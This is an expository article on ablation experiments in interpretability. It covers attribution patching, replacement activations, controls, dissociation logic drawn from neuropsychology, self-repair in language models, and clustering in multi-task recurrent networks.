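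The straight-line approximation also introduces errors. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated with exact effects for the connections between components and found a fairly weak correlation (an R² of 0.27), with the estimates about twice as large as the exact effects. The approximation can also underestimate the effects of attention heads. *AtP* (2024), which proposes a refinement of the method, explains that the gradient can be close to zero when a head's attention is already almost entirely on one token, or almost entirely off it. The estimate is then tiny, even though a full swap would redirect the attention.

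Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, detect unreliable scores by dividing the size of the next term in the approximation by the size of the original estimate. The next term is half the curvature of *M* times the square of the difference in activations. If the estimate is 0.4 and the next term is 0.3, the result is 0.75, and the estimate could be badly wrong. They found that the relevant curvature comes mostly from the rest of the network, so one cannot predict the error by examining the unit alone.

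Another remedy is to average the gradient at several points between the two inputs, as Li and Subramani did. They also tried a second attribution method, whose circuits for the same tasks overlapped little with the first method's. Attribution scores are therefore best treated as a shortlist to test by ablation.

### Replacing the activations

A disabled unit still has to output something, and the choice of replacement determines what the ablation removes. There are four common choices:

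| Ablation | Replacement | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Everything, including the unit's average output |
| Mean | The unit's average over a reference set of inputs | Whatever varies across that set |
| Resample | Its activation on another input from the set | The same, but it adds information about the other input |
| Counterfactual | Its activation on the paired alternative input | Only what differs between the pair, replaced by the version that fits the wrong answer |

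The same replacements work for a direction in activation space if the researcher changes only the activity along it.

Setting a region's activations to zero is the easiest way to ablate it, but zero may be a value that a unit never outputs. Suppose a unit's activation *a* always lies between 4.5 and 5.5, and the next unit outputs 5 − *a*, or 0 if that is negative. The next unit then never outputs more than 0.5 during training, but it outputs 5 when *a* is set to zero. If the later layers that receive this output serve both the Anti and the decision task, both tasks may fail, even though neither needed the information in *a*. The ablation matrix would then wrongly show the region as shared. Setting *a* to its mean of 5 would remove the same information but keep the next unit's output within its usual range.

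*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes how zeroing a transformer component that is irrelevant to a task can disturb later components that are relevant, because they share the residual stream. The risk is smaller if training included something similar to zeroing. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that zeros are typically abnormal only for networks trained without layer dropout, which randomly skips layers during training.

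However, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeroing did significantly less damage than using the mean, at least in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. This may be because many units in such networks output exactly zero on most inputs, so zero would be a more common input to later layers than the mean.

The effect of mean ablation depends on the reference set, the trials used to compute the mean. If a unit outputs 5 on every Anti trial and 0 on every decision trial, as in the earlier example, its mean over Anti trials is 5. Replacing its output with that mean changes nothing on those trials, even if the Anti task depends on the unit. If the reference set contains equal numbers of trials from both tasks, the mean is 2.5 and the ablation changes the unit's output. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*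 (2024) describes the fact that mean and resample ablation preserve what is constant as an advantage, because researchers can then isolate one language task and ignore generic grammar processing. In a study of what tasks share, however, that generic processing may be what researchers want to find.

The mean can also be a value that a unit never produces, such as 5 for a unit that outputs 0 on half of the inputs and 10 on the rest. Resampling avoids this by using a real activation from a different input. But the replacement carries information about that other input, so it may conflict with the rest of the network's activity.

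Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this second kind of harm spoofing, and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of information about the actual input. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage. Neither that constant nor zero contains any information about the input, so they attribute any extra damage from zeroing to spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small, with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the best constant changed the model's predictions only 11% as much as zero did, 33% as much as the mean and 18% as much as resampling. So on this task, most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement value.

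Optimal ablation doesn't help with the unit that outputs 5 on every Anti trial, though, because the best constant for the Anti task is 5, which leaves the network unchanged.

Counterfactual ablation removes information and also supplies activations that support the wrong answer. Han and colleagues compared three ablation methods in the language model Qwen2.5-32B by ablating the neurons that mattered most to one formal reasoning task and testing the model on others. Accuracy fell by an average of 32.9 points when they replaced activations with counterfactual values, 8.0 with means and 6.2 with zeros. The size of a loss is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which replacement values were used.

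A task's survival is also weaker evidence that it doesn't need a region when the region is ablated with counterfactual values. A unit with the same activation on both inputs is left unchanged, so the task may still need it. Attribution patching misses these units too, so a study that uses it to choose regions and then disables them with counterfactual values misses them at both steps.

Repeating an experiment with a different replacement is therefore worthwhile. When Han and colleagues did so, the losses were smaller but fell on the same kinds of tasks. Li and Subramani used zeros for their main results, and the losses from ablating whole components correlated at 0.97 with those under mean ablation. Methods for choosing a region may not work as well across replacements. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) found that strong gradient-based methods did noticeably worse when the ablation used zeros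 instead of swapped activations.

### Controls, necessity and the specificity gap

Disabling any large region may harm a network somewhat, even if the region does nothing special for a task. As a control, Li and Subramani ablate a random region from outside the circuit with the same numbers of attention heads and MLP blocks. The types have to match because an MLP block usually does much more than a single head. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks are about 4% of the components but made up 26% to 49% of the circuits found with one attribution method. A random region matched only in size would consist mostly of heads, so ablating it would probably do too little harm for a fair comparison.

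They then define the necessity of a circuit for its task as

necessity = (accuracy under control ablation − accuracy under circuit ablation) / baseline accuracy

Suppose the network scores 90% intact, 80% with the control region ablated, and 40% with the circuit ablated. The necessity is (80 − 40)/90 = 0.44. Without the control comparison, the circuit would appear to account for (90 − 40)/90 = 0.56 of the accuracy. A single random region may be unusually important or unimportant, so it is better to draw several.

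A matched control isn't always available. On addition problems, the top tenth of Gemma 2 2B's components included on average 23.7 of its 26 MLP blocks. That leaves only two or three blocks outside the circuit, far too few for a control of the same type and size. Zeroing nearly all the MLP blocks would also probably ruin any task, so a high necessity would be hard to interpret.

Necessity doesn't measure specificity either, since a circuit that every task needs can have a high necessity for all of them. For that, Li and Subramani use the specificity gap:

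specificity gap = loss from ablating the task's own circuit − mean loss from ablating other tasks' circuits

If a task loses 50 points when its own circuit is ablated, and 10 and 20 points when two other circuits are ablated, the gap is 50 − (10 + 20)/2 = 35 points.

A hypothetical ablation matrix includes that task, A, and two others, B and C. The intact network scores 90% on A and B but only 55% on C, where guessing gives 50%. The three circuits have the same size and composition, so the same control works for all three.

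| Region ablated | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's circuit | 50 | 30 | 5 |
| B's circuit | 10 | 40 | 5 |
| C's circuit | 20 | 30 | 5 |
| Random control | 10 | 28 | 4 |

The specificity gap compares entries within one column, so it never compares an easy task with a hard one. This partly addresses Damasceno's warning about single dissociations. In the first row, B loses 30 points from the ablation of A's circuit, but it loses 28 from a random ablation. Most of the 30-point loss is therefore general fragility, and the row alone overstates how important A's circuit is to B. B's specificity gap is only 40 − 30 = 10 points.

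Within a column, the circuits being compared may differ in size or in the types of component they contain, in which case each needs its own control. The mean in the formula can also hide differences between the other circuits' effects. Task A would have the same gap of 35 whether ablating the other two circuits caused losses of 0 and 30 points or 10 and 20. In the first case, though, A would depend substantially on one of those circuits and not at all on the other, which is a good reason to publish the whole matrix.

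### Floors, ceilings and unequal tasks

Task C's score could fall by only 5 points, and it fell by all 5 each time a circuit was ablated. This floor effect makes the task appear to survive every ablation. Li and Subramani found a real case in a task that required models to evaluate logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)". Gemma 2 2B scored 51% on it, barely above guessing, so they expected the task's circuit to have a necessity near zero.

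One can correct for chance by dividing the loss by the most that the task could lose:

corrected loss = (baseline − accuracy after ablation) / (baseline − chance)

If A is a multiple-choice task with four options, guessing gives 25% accuracy, and the loss from A's own circuit becomes 50/65, or 77%. C's losses become 5/5, or 100%. *Matryoshka attribution* similarly adjusts one of its scores, which has a floor of about 0.5 under zero ablation, by doubling it and subtracting 1.

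The correction is unreliable when the baseline is close to chance, because it divides by a small number. With 200 test examples, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points, which is more than C could lose. Excluding such tasks is safer. Han and colleagues counted a model as correct only if it preferred the right answer on both versions of a problem, so guessing would give 25%. They included a task only if the model scored at least 60%.

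Accuracy also misses damage that doesn't change the network's top answer. If the intact network gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 and the ablated network gives it 0.55, the measured loss of accuracy is zero, and the task would count as spared even though the region contributed to it. Recording the log-probability of the right answer as well would reveal the damage. Accuracy also can't measure further damage once an ablation has reduced a task to chance. If ablating either of two circuits reduces a task to chance, the task's specificity gap is zero, even if one circuit contributes far more than the other.

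Choosing tasks with similar baselines makes rows of the matrix easier to compare. In Han and colleagues' tests, average accuracy was between 81% and 85% in all four kinds of task. Similar baselines are not enough, though. Tasks A and B have the same baseline, but the random control shows that B is much more fragile.

### The size of the region

If the ablated region is too small, the rest of the network may compensate for its loss and still perform a task that normally uses the region. Meyes and colleagues found that removing two units together did more damage than the sum of removing each alone. If the region is too large, every task fails. No size in between is obviously correct, so researchers usually try several.

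The results can depend on how one summarises them. Han and colleagues varied the size from the top 0.05% to the top 5% of positively scored neurons in Qwen2.5-32B. They compared the losses on tasks of the same kind as the one used to choose the neurons with the losses on tasks of other kinds:

| Neurons ablated | Loss on same kind | Loss on other kinds | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
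| Top 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 | 13.8 |
| Top 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 16.3 |
| Top 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 22.8 |
| Top 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 | 26.4 |

The ratio falls as the region grows, which suggests that the extra neurons are less specific. But the specificity gap, which measures the difference, almost doubles. Both summaries are correct, but a study that reported only one of them, at a single region size, could mislead readers.

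A region's size may also differ from the stated percentage. Li and Subramani took the top 10% of components or neurons for each example and kept those selected in at least half of the examples. Individual neurons recurred far less often than whole components, so in Gemma 2 2B the component circuits contained about 24 of 234 components (10%), while the neuron circuits contained an average of only 2,242 of 239,616 neurons (less than 1%). Comparing the two kinds of circuit therefore also means comparing large regions with small ones.

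Regions of the same actual size can have very different effects when ablated. Meyes and colleagues removed 1%, 5%, 10% and 25% of the filters (groups of units that detect the same pattern across an image) from each convolutional layer of VGG-19, a large image classifier. Removing more filters generally did more damage, but the amount varied greatly between layers. A random control for a group of filters should therefore come from the same layer.

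## What follows when one task fails and another survives?

An ablation matrix shows which tasks a damaged network can still do. Researchers have to infer from it how the intact network does those tasks, and most patterns of failure and survival have more than one explanation. Neuropsychologists have argued about these inferences since the 1950s, first using evidence from patients and later from small artificial networks that they damaged on purpose.

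### When only one task fails

Suppose two tasks share a pool of 100 interchangeable units. The easy task needs any 40 of them and the hard task needs any 80. Ablating any 30 units leaves 70, so the hard task fails and the easy one survives. Someone who tried only one set of 30 might conclude that those units belong to the hard task, even though neither task has any units of its own.

A damaged knee can have a similar effect, as Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) point out in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*. A person may walk normally but be unable to run, even though walking uses the knee too.

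The psychologist Tim Shallice called such a pattern a resource artefact. The philosopher Martin Davies describes an early example in *Double Dissociation* (2010). In 1930 Karl Lashley reported that destroying more than 15% of a rat's cortex, in any location, seriously disturbed its ability to run a complex maze. Rats could still run a simpler maze after losing up to 50%. Destroying 30% anywhere would therefore have dissociated the two mazes.

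Lashley also found that rats lost a learned brightness discrimination only after damage to one particular area, so location mattered for that task. In a network, ablating matched control regions likewise tests whether location matters.

A control can't rule out a smaller pool inside the chosen region that serves both tasks. The experimenter can test for one by ablating more and more of the region. If the network can still perform the easy task after the whole region has been ablated, the task did not depend on a pool there, unless another region compensated.

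A single dissociation is more informative when the easy task fails and the hard one survives. No ablation of the pool of 100 units could produce that result. Nick Chater gives the real case of phonological dyslexia, in which patients can read familiar words but not made-up ones, and notes that this pattern alone challenges some network models of reading. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, reports that damage to his single-route reading models could imitate the loss of irregular words but not of made-up ones. This argument requires "easy" to mean resistant to damage in general, which the experimenter can measure with random ablations.

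### Why a double dissociation is stronger

If two tasks share one pool, a double dissociation is impossible. The easy task fails only when fewer than 40 units remain, and the hard task survives only when at least 80 remain, so no ablation can make the easy task fail while the hard task survives.

Suppose that losing units never improves performance on either task. If performance on both tasks depended only on how many units of a single pool remain, an ablation that leaves at least as many units as another would leave performance at least as good on both tasks. So if one ablation is worse for task A and the other is worse for task B, the tasks cannot depend only on the number of units remaining in a single pool.

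The comparison has to be between ablations, though, and not between tasks. Davies sets out Shallice's demonstration of this. Imagine that task A withstands moderate damage and then collapses, while task B declines steadily. Two ablations of the same pool might give these scores:

| Share of pool ablated | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95 | 70 |
| 80% | 5 | 20 |

Comparing down the columns, the larger ablation is worse for both tasks, even though across the rows the smaller one seems to affect mainly B and the larger one mainly A. So this is not a double dissociation, which requires each ablation to be the more harmful one for a different task. With two tasks, this means that both specificity gaps are positive.

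The differences also have to be larger than the noise. Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray observe in *Wanted* that researchers had discussed what dissociations imply much more carefully than how to tell whether one is present. They propose definitions based on statistical tests. Davies reports that these include a test for a significant difference between a patient's scores on the two tasks.

Even a large, significant cross-over rules out only the possibility that both tasks draw on a single pool. Suppose there are two pools of 100 units. Task A needs 80 units from pool 1 and 40 from pool 2, and task B needs 40 from pool 1 and 80 from pool 2. Ablating 30 units of pool 1 stops A and spares B, and ablating 30 units of pool 2 stops B and spares A. This is a clean double dissociation, even though both tasks need both pools and would fail if either pool were ablated entirely.

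### Plaut's reading network

Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, studied a trained network that behaves much like the two-pool example and pronounces written words by way of their meanings. Some brain-damaged patients read concrete words such as "bed" better than abstract words such as "loss", and at least one patient showed the opposite pattern. By the usual logic, this pattern of deficits suggests separate systems for the two kinds of word.

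The network has no such systems. All its connections take part in processing both kinds of word. A feedforward pathway from the letters produces a rough first version of the meaning, and a recurrent "clean-up" pathway then refines it. Plaut removed connections from one pathway at a time:

| Damage | Effect |
|---|---|
| 20% of the feedforward connections from letters | Abstract words severely impaired, concrete words relatively spared |
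| 70% of the recurrent connections to the clean-up units | Concrete words more impaired than abstract words |

This happens because the network represents concrete words with more semantic features, such as "has legs" or "found on farms", that tend to occur together. During training, the network therefore develops stronger attractors for these words. An attractor is a stable pattern of activity that the recurrent connections settle into from nearby starting points. If the initial pattern for a concrete word is poor, the clean-up pathway can still move it to the right meaning. But concrete words also depend more on that pathway, so damage to it causes more errors on them.

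Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simpler network, with only a layer for letters and a layer for meaning. They trained ten networks on 80 words and made ten copies of each, giving 100 simulated patients. They then removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. When the connections from letters to meaning were damaged, the networks usually had more trouble with abstract words, but at every level of damage some had more trouble with concrete words. They count this as a double dissociation from damage to a single set of connections.

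That criterion is weak because a network counted as having a selective deficit if its error was larger on one kind of word than on the other. Even if damage affected both kinds equally on average, some of 100 randomly damaged networks would probably do worse on one kind and some on the other. Removing recurrent connections within the meaning layer had a much more consistent effect. It hurt concrete words more, except in a few borderline cases at low levels of damage. Malharin and colleagues describe this as a division of labour and a partial modularity.

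Bullinaria thinks Plaut's conclusion differs from his own mainly in terminology. This seems right to me only if "module" can mean a part that performs a distinct computation.

The double dissociation correctly indicates that the feedforward and clean-up pathways perform different computations. It doesn't indicate that one pathway handles concrete words and the other handles abstract words. The network is functionally modular in its computations but not in its tasks.

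### A Donkey Kong transistor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) ablated a system that engineers already understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and early Atari consoles, running the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

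Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two. Some of those 385 removals stopped only one game, so it would be easy to pair a "Donkey Kong transistor" with a "Space Invaders transistor" and report a double dissociation.

Jonas and Kording call such a conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding binary digits, and none is specific to a game. If removing a transistor stops only Donkey Kong, presumably it was the only one of the three games that needed a certain operation to start, and a fourth game might need that operation too.

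Donkey Kong needs that transistor to start, but Space Invaders doesn't. Limited resources can't explain this difference, and neither can noise, because the simulated processor is deterministic. Still, it would be a mistake to name the transistor's function after the task that failed. Jonas and Kording suggest that ablations would be more meaningful if the processor could repeat a single operation, such as the same piece of arithmetic at every step. For a neural network, that means adding columns to the matrix for simpler tasks that each require as few operations as possible.

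A double dissociation can occur in a system that has no distinct parts at the relevant level. Shallice's example, which Davies quotes, is a pair of patients with blind spots in different places. One sees perfectly at 9° from the centre of gaze but not at 15°, and the other does the reverse. The cells for 9° and 15° belong to one continuous map and do the same job for different places.

A system can also have separate modules that dissociations don't reveal. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes the systematic lesioning of a simple electrical system, and argues that double dissociations in a modular system typically won't reveal its modules. One reason is that tasks can share modules. If every task needs one module to read the input and another to choose the response, ablating either module stops every task, so the matrix of ablation effects contains no dissociations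 even if the modules have entirely separate functions.

### Extreme cases among random ablations

A double dissociation can also result from choosing the most striking cases. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (1998) trained a network with 200 hidden units to produce English plurals and past tenses, then made 1,065 separate lesions to it, each removing a random 3% of its connections.

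The lesions were equally severe, but their effects varied. Scores on regular verbs and irregular nouns, measured as percentages of the intact network's performance, each formed a skewed bell curve, and the two were only partly correlated. A few lesions therefore badly damaged performance on regular verbs while leaving irregular nouns nearly intact, and a few did the opposite. Juola and Plunkett compare a researcher who selects such cases to a neurologist in an emergency ward, where unusual patients attract the attention and journal articles.

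Part of the variation probably came from the small number of test words. The training set contained only 26 irregular nouns, and the intact network got 20 of them right. Getting one of those 20 wrong therefore lowered the normalised score by five points.

Davies reports a larger study from 2006, in which Plunkett and Bandelow applied 13,720 random lesions to copies of a similar network. Each lesion removed 1% of the connections. Under their strictest definition, a category counted as intact at 95% or more of its baseline and impaired at 50% or less. By that standard, 126 lesions impaired irregular verbs but spared regular ones, and one lesion did the reverse.

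Davies uses these counts to estimate how likely a double dissociation is in a network with a single route. The chance that two random lesions show opposite patterns is 2 × (126/13,720) × (1/13,720), or about 1.3 in a million. By Bayes' theorem, the evidence favours a two-route network over a single-route one by the ratio

P(double dissociation | two routes) / P(double dissociation | one route)

If pairs of random lesions in a two-route network gave opposite patterns once in a thousand, the ratio would be about 750, which is strong evidence. But this holds only for a pair picked at random. A researcher who searches all 13,720 lesions for the best pair is quite likely to find opposite patterns in a single-route network, as Plunkett and Bandelow did. The evidence is then almost worthless because the ratio's denominator is no longer tiny.

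### What defenders reply

Shallice argued in 1988 that a double dissociation does not prove modularity. He complained that researchers treated modular explanations "as almost having the force of a logical inference", and he listed several non-modular systems that could produce a double dissociation, including continuous maps and overlapping processing regions. His own claim was narrower: nothing at the time suggested that two lesions within a "properly distributed network" could produce a strong double dissociation. Small early models had seemed to produce one, but only because single neurons in them acted as modules.

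Bullinaria and Chater tested this claim in 1995 and concluded that only single dissociations were possible without modularity or such small-scale artefacts. In the networks they studied, regular items were more robust than irregular ones. Consistent items reinforce each other during training, since a weight change that helps one also helps the rest. Bullinaria later qualified this conclusion, finding that damage spread over a whole distributed network could produce a strong double dissociation between frequent irregular items and rare regular ones. Frequency and regularity both protect an item from damage, so when one group is more frequent and the other more regular, either can be the more impaired.

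Davies offers a more general defence. He argues that neuropsychologists, like other scientists, infer the best available explanation, and that evidence doesn't have to be conclusive to be useful. In his view, the network models mainly added to the explanations that researchers must weigh when they find a double dissociation. Chater is more sceptical. He holds that double dissociation, as an abstract principle, can't reliably uncover cognitive structure, and that researchers must judge each case on its merits.

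The two positions are closer on this point than they sound, and artificial networks make them much easier to weigh. Davies suggests training a network with one route for regular verbs and another for irregular verbs, then damaging it at random to see how often double dissociations occur.

Several safeguards address the selection problem:

- **Fix the regions in advance.** If the experimenter chooses regions by their activations or attribution scores, and not by the losses they cause, then the losses are a fair test.
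- **Test on new examples.** This removes dissociations that came from a few lucky or unlucky test items.
- **Compare with many random regions.** One of Plunkett and Bandelow's definitions required a score two standard deviations above the average lesioned network on one category and two below it on the other.
- **Repeat the whole procedure in other networks.** Unit 12 in one network has no special relation to unit 12 in another, so the experimenter has to choose the regions again in each.

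Testing on new examples is not enough to show that a network has a module. In one particular network, a random 3% of connections might really matter more for irregular nouns, in which case the dissociation would persist on new nouns. The effect would be real but poor evidence of a module, because retraining from different initial weights would spread the same function across other connections.

Plunkett and Bandelow point out that a single-route account gives a reason to expect one dissociation to be much rarer than the other, while a modular account does not. Their ratio of 126 to 1 is what one would expect if irregular verbs were simply more fragile than regular ones.

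None of these safeguards would have changed the interpretation of Plaut's network. The difference between its pathways is systematic, so it should recur on new words and in new networks. Detecting that both pathways help process both kinds of word requires more complete ablations or an analysis of what each pathway computes.

### When a task survives

Half of the evidence in a double dissociation is that a task survived damage to a region. This shows that the damaged network can do the task without the region, but not that the intact network doesn't use the region for that task.

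Suppose a network has two duplicate parts, each sufficient for a task. Ablating either one costs nothing, and a matrix of single ablations would suggest that neither matters. Ablating both costs everything. Now compare a network in which the task needs both parts:

| Parts left intact | Score with duplicates | Score when both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Part 1 only | 1 | 0 |
| Part 2 only | 1 | 0 |
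| Both | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the credit for a result among the parts that produce it. Starting with every part ablated, we restore the parts one at a time and credit each with the improvement that follows. A part's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. With the duplicates, whichever part is restored first gets a credit of 1 and the other gets 0. Each is first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

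For *n* parts, the value of part *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other parts, |*S*| is the number of parts in it, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only those parts are intact.

The Shapley value doesn't distinguish duplicates from parts that are both necessary, because each part gets 1/2 in both cases. Subtracting the two single losses from the joint loss does distinguish them, giving 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for the duplicates and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 when both parts are needed. A positive result suggests that the parts can substitute for each other.

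Duplicates can even create a false double dissociation. Suppose task A needs part Z and either X or Y, while task B needs only X. The single ablations give:

| Part ablated | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| X | Survives | Fails |
| Y | Survives | Survives |
| Z | Fails | Survives |

X and Z form a perfect double dissociation, and X seems unrelated to task A. But ablating X and Y together stops both tasks. The Shapley values for task A are 2/3 for Z and 1/6 each for X and Y, and they correctly reflect that X can contribute to both tasks. Béna and Goodman cite evidence that single-lesion experiments, including double dissociations, can give a biased picture of causes.

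Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of possible sets doubles with every added part. Twenty units have about a million sets, which is feasible for a small network. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, which form far too many sets to test, although they form only 27,261 pairs. Researchers can estimate the values by sampling random orders of the parts. The calculation also relies on scores from networks with most of their parts ablated, where the choice of replacement activations matters even more than usual.

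### Self-repair in language models

The surviving parts of a network can reduce the damage from an ablation even if they don't duplicate the part that was removed. *The Hydra Effect* reported in 2023 that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. Its experiments replaced a layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts, then measured how the later layers' direct effects on the answer changed. The effect also appeared in models trained without dropout, a method that teaches a network to cope with missing parts, so dropout can't be its only cause.

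The weights stay fixed during an ablation, so this compensation involves no learning, unlike recovery after a brain injury. Later layers produce different outputs because they receive different inputs.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reviews what researchers have found since, including "backup name movers", attention heads that help supply a name when the heads that normally supply it are missing. Researchers found this and other forms of self-repair by ablating a component and looking for others that changed. According to the paper, the most systematic earlier study concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. All the compensating components found so far are in late layers. The paper attributes this to a measurement that becomes less reliable further from the output, so compensation in earlier layers may have gone unnoticed.

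The paper claims that compensation is a "standing coefficient", a fixed relation between components that exists before any ablation. A simplified example shows how this could look like repair. Suppose component 1 adds 10 to the score of the right answer, and component 2 always subtracts 40% of whatever component 1 adds. The intact total is 10 − 4 = 6. Zeroing component 1 also removes the subtraction, so the total falls by 6 instead of 10. Component 2 is following the same rule as before, but it seems to have repaired 4 points of damage. *The Hydra Effect* had already found late MLP blocks that lower the score of the model's most likely token, and these blocks could behave this way.

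The task loses 6 points without component 1, but the component itself contributes more than that, so 10 is the better measure of its contribution.

The paper calls the size of the change an ablation makes its "dose", and points out that the data determine the dose for each prompt. Mean ablation may therefore give a component a large dose on task A and almost none on task B, so task B may survive because the ablation barely changed anything. Recording how far each ablation moves the activations in each task would show whether this happened.

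### When a task fails

Failure is usually better evidence than survival, because it shows that the ablation affected the task. The task may still have failed for the wrong reason, such as the abnormal activations that zeroing can cause. If it fails under zero ablation but survives when the experimenter substitutes ordinary values, abnormal activations probably caused the failure.

Abnormal activations could also produce a double dissociation. Davies describes simulations by Kello and colleagues that varied a single multiplier on the input to all the hidden units. Low values left the network better at new items than at exceptions to the rules, and high values did the reverse. The two deficits therefore involved no difference in location. Two ablations might have similar effects if one raised the total input to later units and the other lowered it.

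A region may also supply something general that many tasks need. Cutting the power to a processor would stop every game, even though the power supply doesn't run the games. A region of a language model that interprets the prompt's format could have the same role. In the recurrent networks described earlier, an ablation that disrupts the fixation output would make every task fail, even if the network still worked out the right directions. Scoring fixation and direction separately would show whether only fixation had failed.

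A region's function is harder to recognise when only some tasks need it. Suppose a region of a language model reads digits. Ablating it would stop arithmetic but not the translation of prose without numbers, so the region would seem specific to arithmetic. Asking the ablated model to copy a number, or to translate a sentence that contains one, would test this. If those tasks fail too, the region handles digits, not arithmetic in particular.

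Two tasks may fail together without sharing anything. Davies notes that a brain injury can damage two separate systems because they are next to each other. Similarly, a region in a network can contain some units that only task A needs and others that only task B needs. Ablating parts of the region separately will usually show whether this is the case.

The table lists the main patterns with the rival explanations that an experimenter would need to exclude.

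| Pattern | What it supports | Rival reading | What would count against the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails, B survives | A depends on the region more than B does | A is more fragile | A survives ablation of matched regions elsewhere, and B survives loss of the whole region |
| Opposite failures after two ablations | The tasks depend differently on the two regions | Both tasks use both regions in different amounts | Each spared task still survives when the whole region is gone |
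| The same, found by searching many regions | The same, but weakly | The regions are extreme cases | The result recurs with regions fixed in advance, new examples and retrained networks |
| A survives | The damaged network can do A without the region | A duplicate or a later layer compensates, or the dose was small | A survives joint ablations and a comparable dose |
| A and B both fail | Both depend on something in the region | Abnormal activations | Both still fail with ordinary replacement values |
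| A and B both fail | The tasks share a specific computation | The region provides a general supply | Simpler tasks with the same inputs and outputs survive |
| A and B both fail | The tasks use the same units | The region contains separate units for each | Both still fail when smaller pieces are ablated separately |

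## What do ablations show in small recurrent networks trained on many tasks?

Small recurrent networks suit these methods because researchers design the tasks and so know which steps each one requires. A network of a few hundred units is also small enough that they can ablate every cluster and test every task. In the best-known studies, ablating a cluster impaired tasks that shared a step, such as remembering a direction, but not the others.

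### The networks and their tasks

At each time step, every unit's activation moves part of the way towards a new value, which depends on the inputs and on the other units:

*h*(*t* + 1) = (1 − γ) *h*(*t*) + γ *f*(*W*_rec *h*(*t*) + *W*_in *u*(*t*) + *b* + noise)

Here *h* is the list of activations, also called the state of the network, and *u* is the list of inputs. *W*_rec holds the weights between the recurrent units, and *W*_in the weights from the inputs. Driscoll and colleagues set γ to 0.2, so each unit keeps 80% of its old activation at each step. For *f* they mostly used softplus, ln(1 + e^*x*), which is always positive and has no upper limit.

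Their networks had 20 inputs: one for fixation, 15 for the rule and four for stimuli. A stimulus is a direction θ on a circle with a strength *A*, and it reaches the network as two numbers, *A* sin θ and *A* cos θ. It can arrive through either of two channels, called modalities. The three outputs are fixation and the sine and cosine of the response direction, which must be within 18° of the right answer. There were 15 tasks:

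| Tasks | What the network must do |
|---|---|
| DelayPro, DelayAnti | Respond towards the stimulus (Pro) or away from it (Anti) once the fixation input goes off |
| MemoryPro, MemoryAnti | The same, but the stimulus disappears before the response |
| ReactPro, ReactAnti | The same, but respond as soon as the stimulus appears |
| Five integration tasks | Respond in the direction of the stronger of two successive stimuli (the tasks differ in which modality counts) |
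| Four matching tasks | Respond to the second of two stimuli if it matches the first by the task's rule |

The tasks share some steps. MemoryAnti involves finding the opposite direction, remembering it, and responding on a signal. MemoryPro shares the last two, and DelayAnti shares the first. An ablation can therefore show whether the network separates whole tasks or the steps that make them up.

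### Clusters in a network with twenty tasks

Driscoll and colleagues set out to explain a 2019 result from Yang and colleagues, who trained networks of 256 recurrent units on 20 tasks of this kind. Yang and colleagues used *k*-means to group the units by their variance in each task, and found about 15 clusters in an example network. They ablated one cluster at a time by zeroing the weights from its units to the recurrent and output units, and tested the network on all 20 tasks after each ablation.

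One cluster was specialised for the Anti tasks, whether the response was immediate or delayed. Two others were specialised for decisions about stimuli, one for modality 1 and the other for modality 2. Another was used in tasks that require comparing two stimuli, whether both were present at once or the earlier one had to be remembered. Yang and colleagues concluded that the units had specialised in processes shared by several tasks rather than in individual tasks.

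Two of the tasks present stimuli in both modalities, but only one modality counts. In context 1 the network must ignore modality 2, and in context 2 it must ignore modality 1. Units fell into three groups based on their variance in each task: those active mainly in context 1, those active mainly in context 2, and those equally active in both. Ablating the first group stopped the network from performing the context 1 task, and ablating the second stopped it from performing the context 2 task. Ablating the shared group impaired every decision task.

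The first two ablations form a double dissociation, even though both tasks also need the shared group. Without the context 1 group, the network could still make decisions about modality 1 when modality 2 was silent, so that group is not simply the network's modality 1 module. The wiring may explain this. The shared group receives both modalities directly, while the other two groups inhibit each other and feed into the shared group. The rule input for context 2 also inhibits the context 1 group. The context 1 group therefore probably biases the network towards modality 1, which matters only when modality 2 is competing with it.

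### The activation function

Clusters did not appear in every network. Yang and colleagues trained 256 networks with different combinations of activation function, architecture, initial weights, and penalties on weights and activity, and kept only those that learned every task. Over 80% of the remaining networks with softplus or ReLU (which outputs *x*, or 0 if *x* is negative) had more than five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh (which ranges from −1 to 1) or rectified tanh (which ranges from 0 to 1) had only two, the fewest the clustering algorithm could return. The other settings affected the number of clusters much less.

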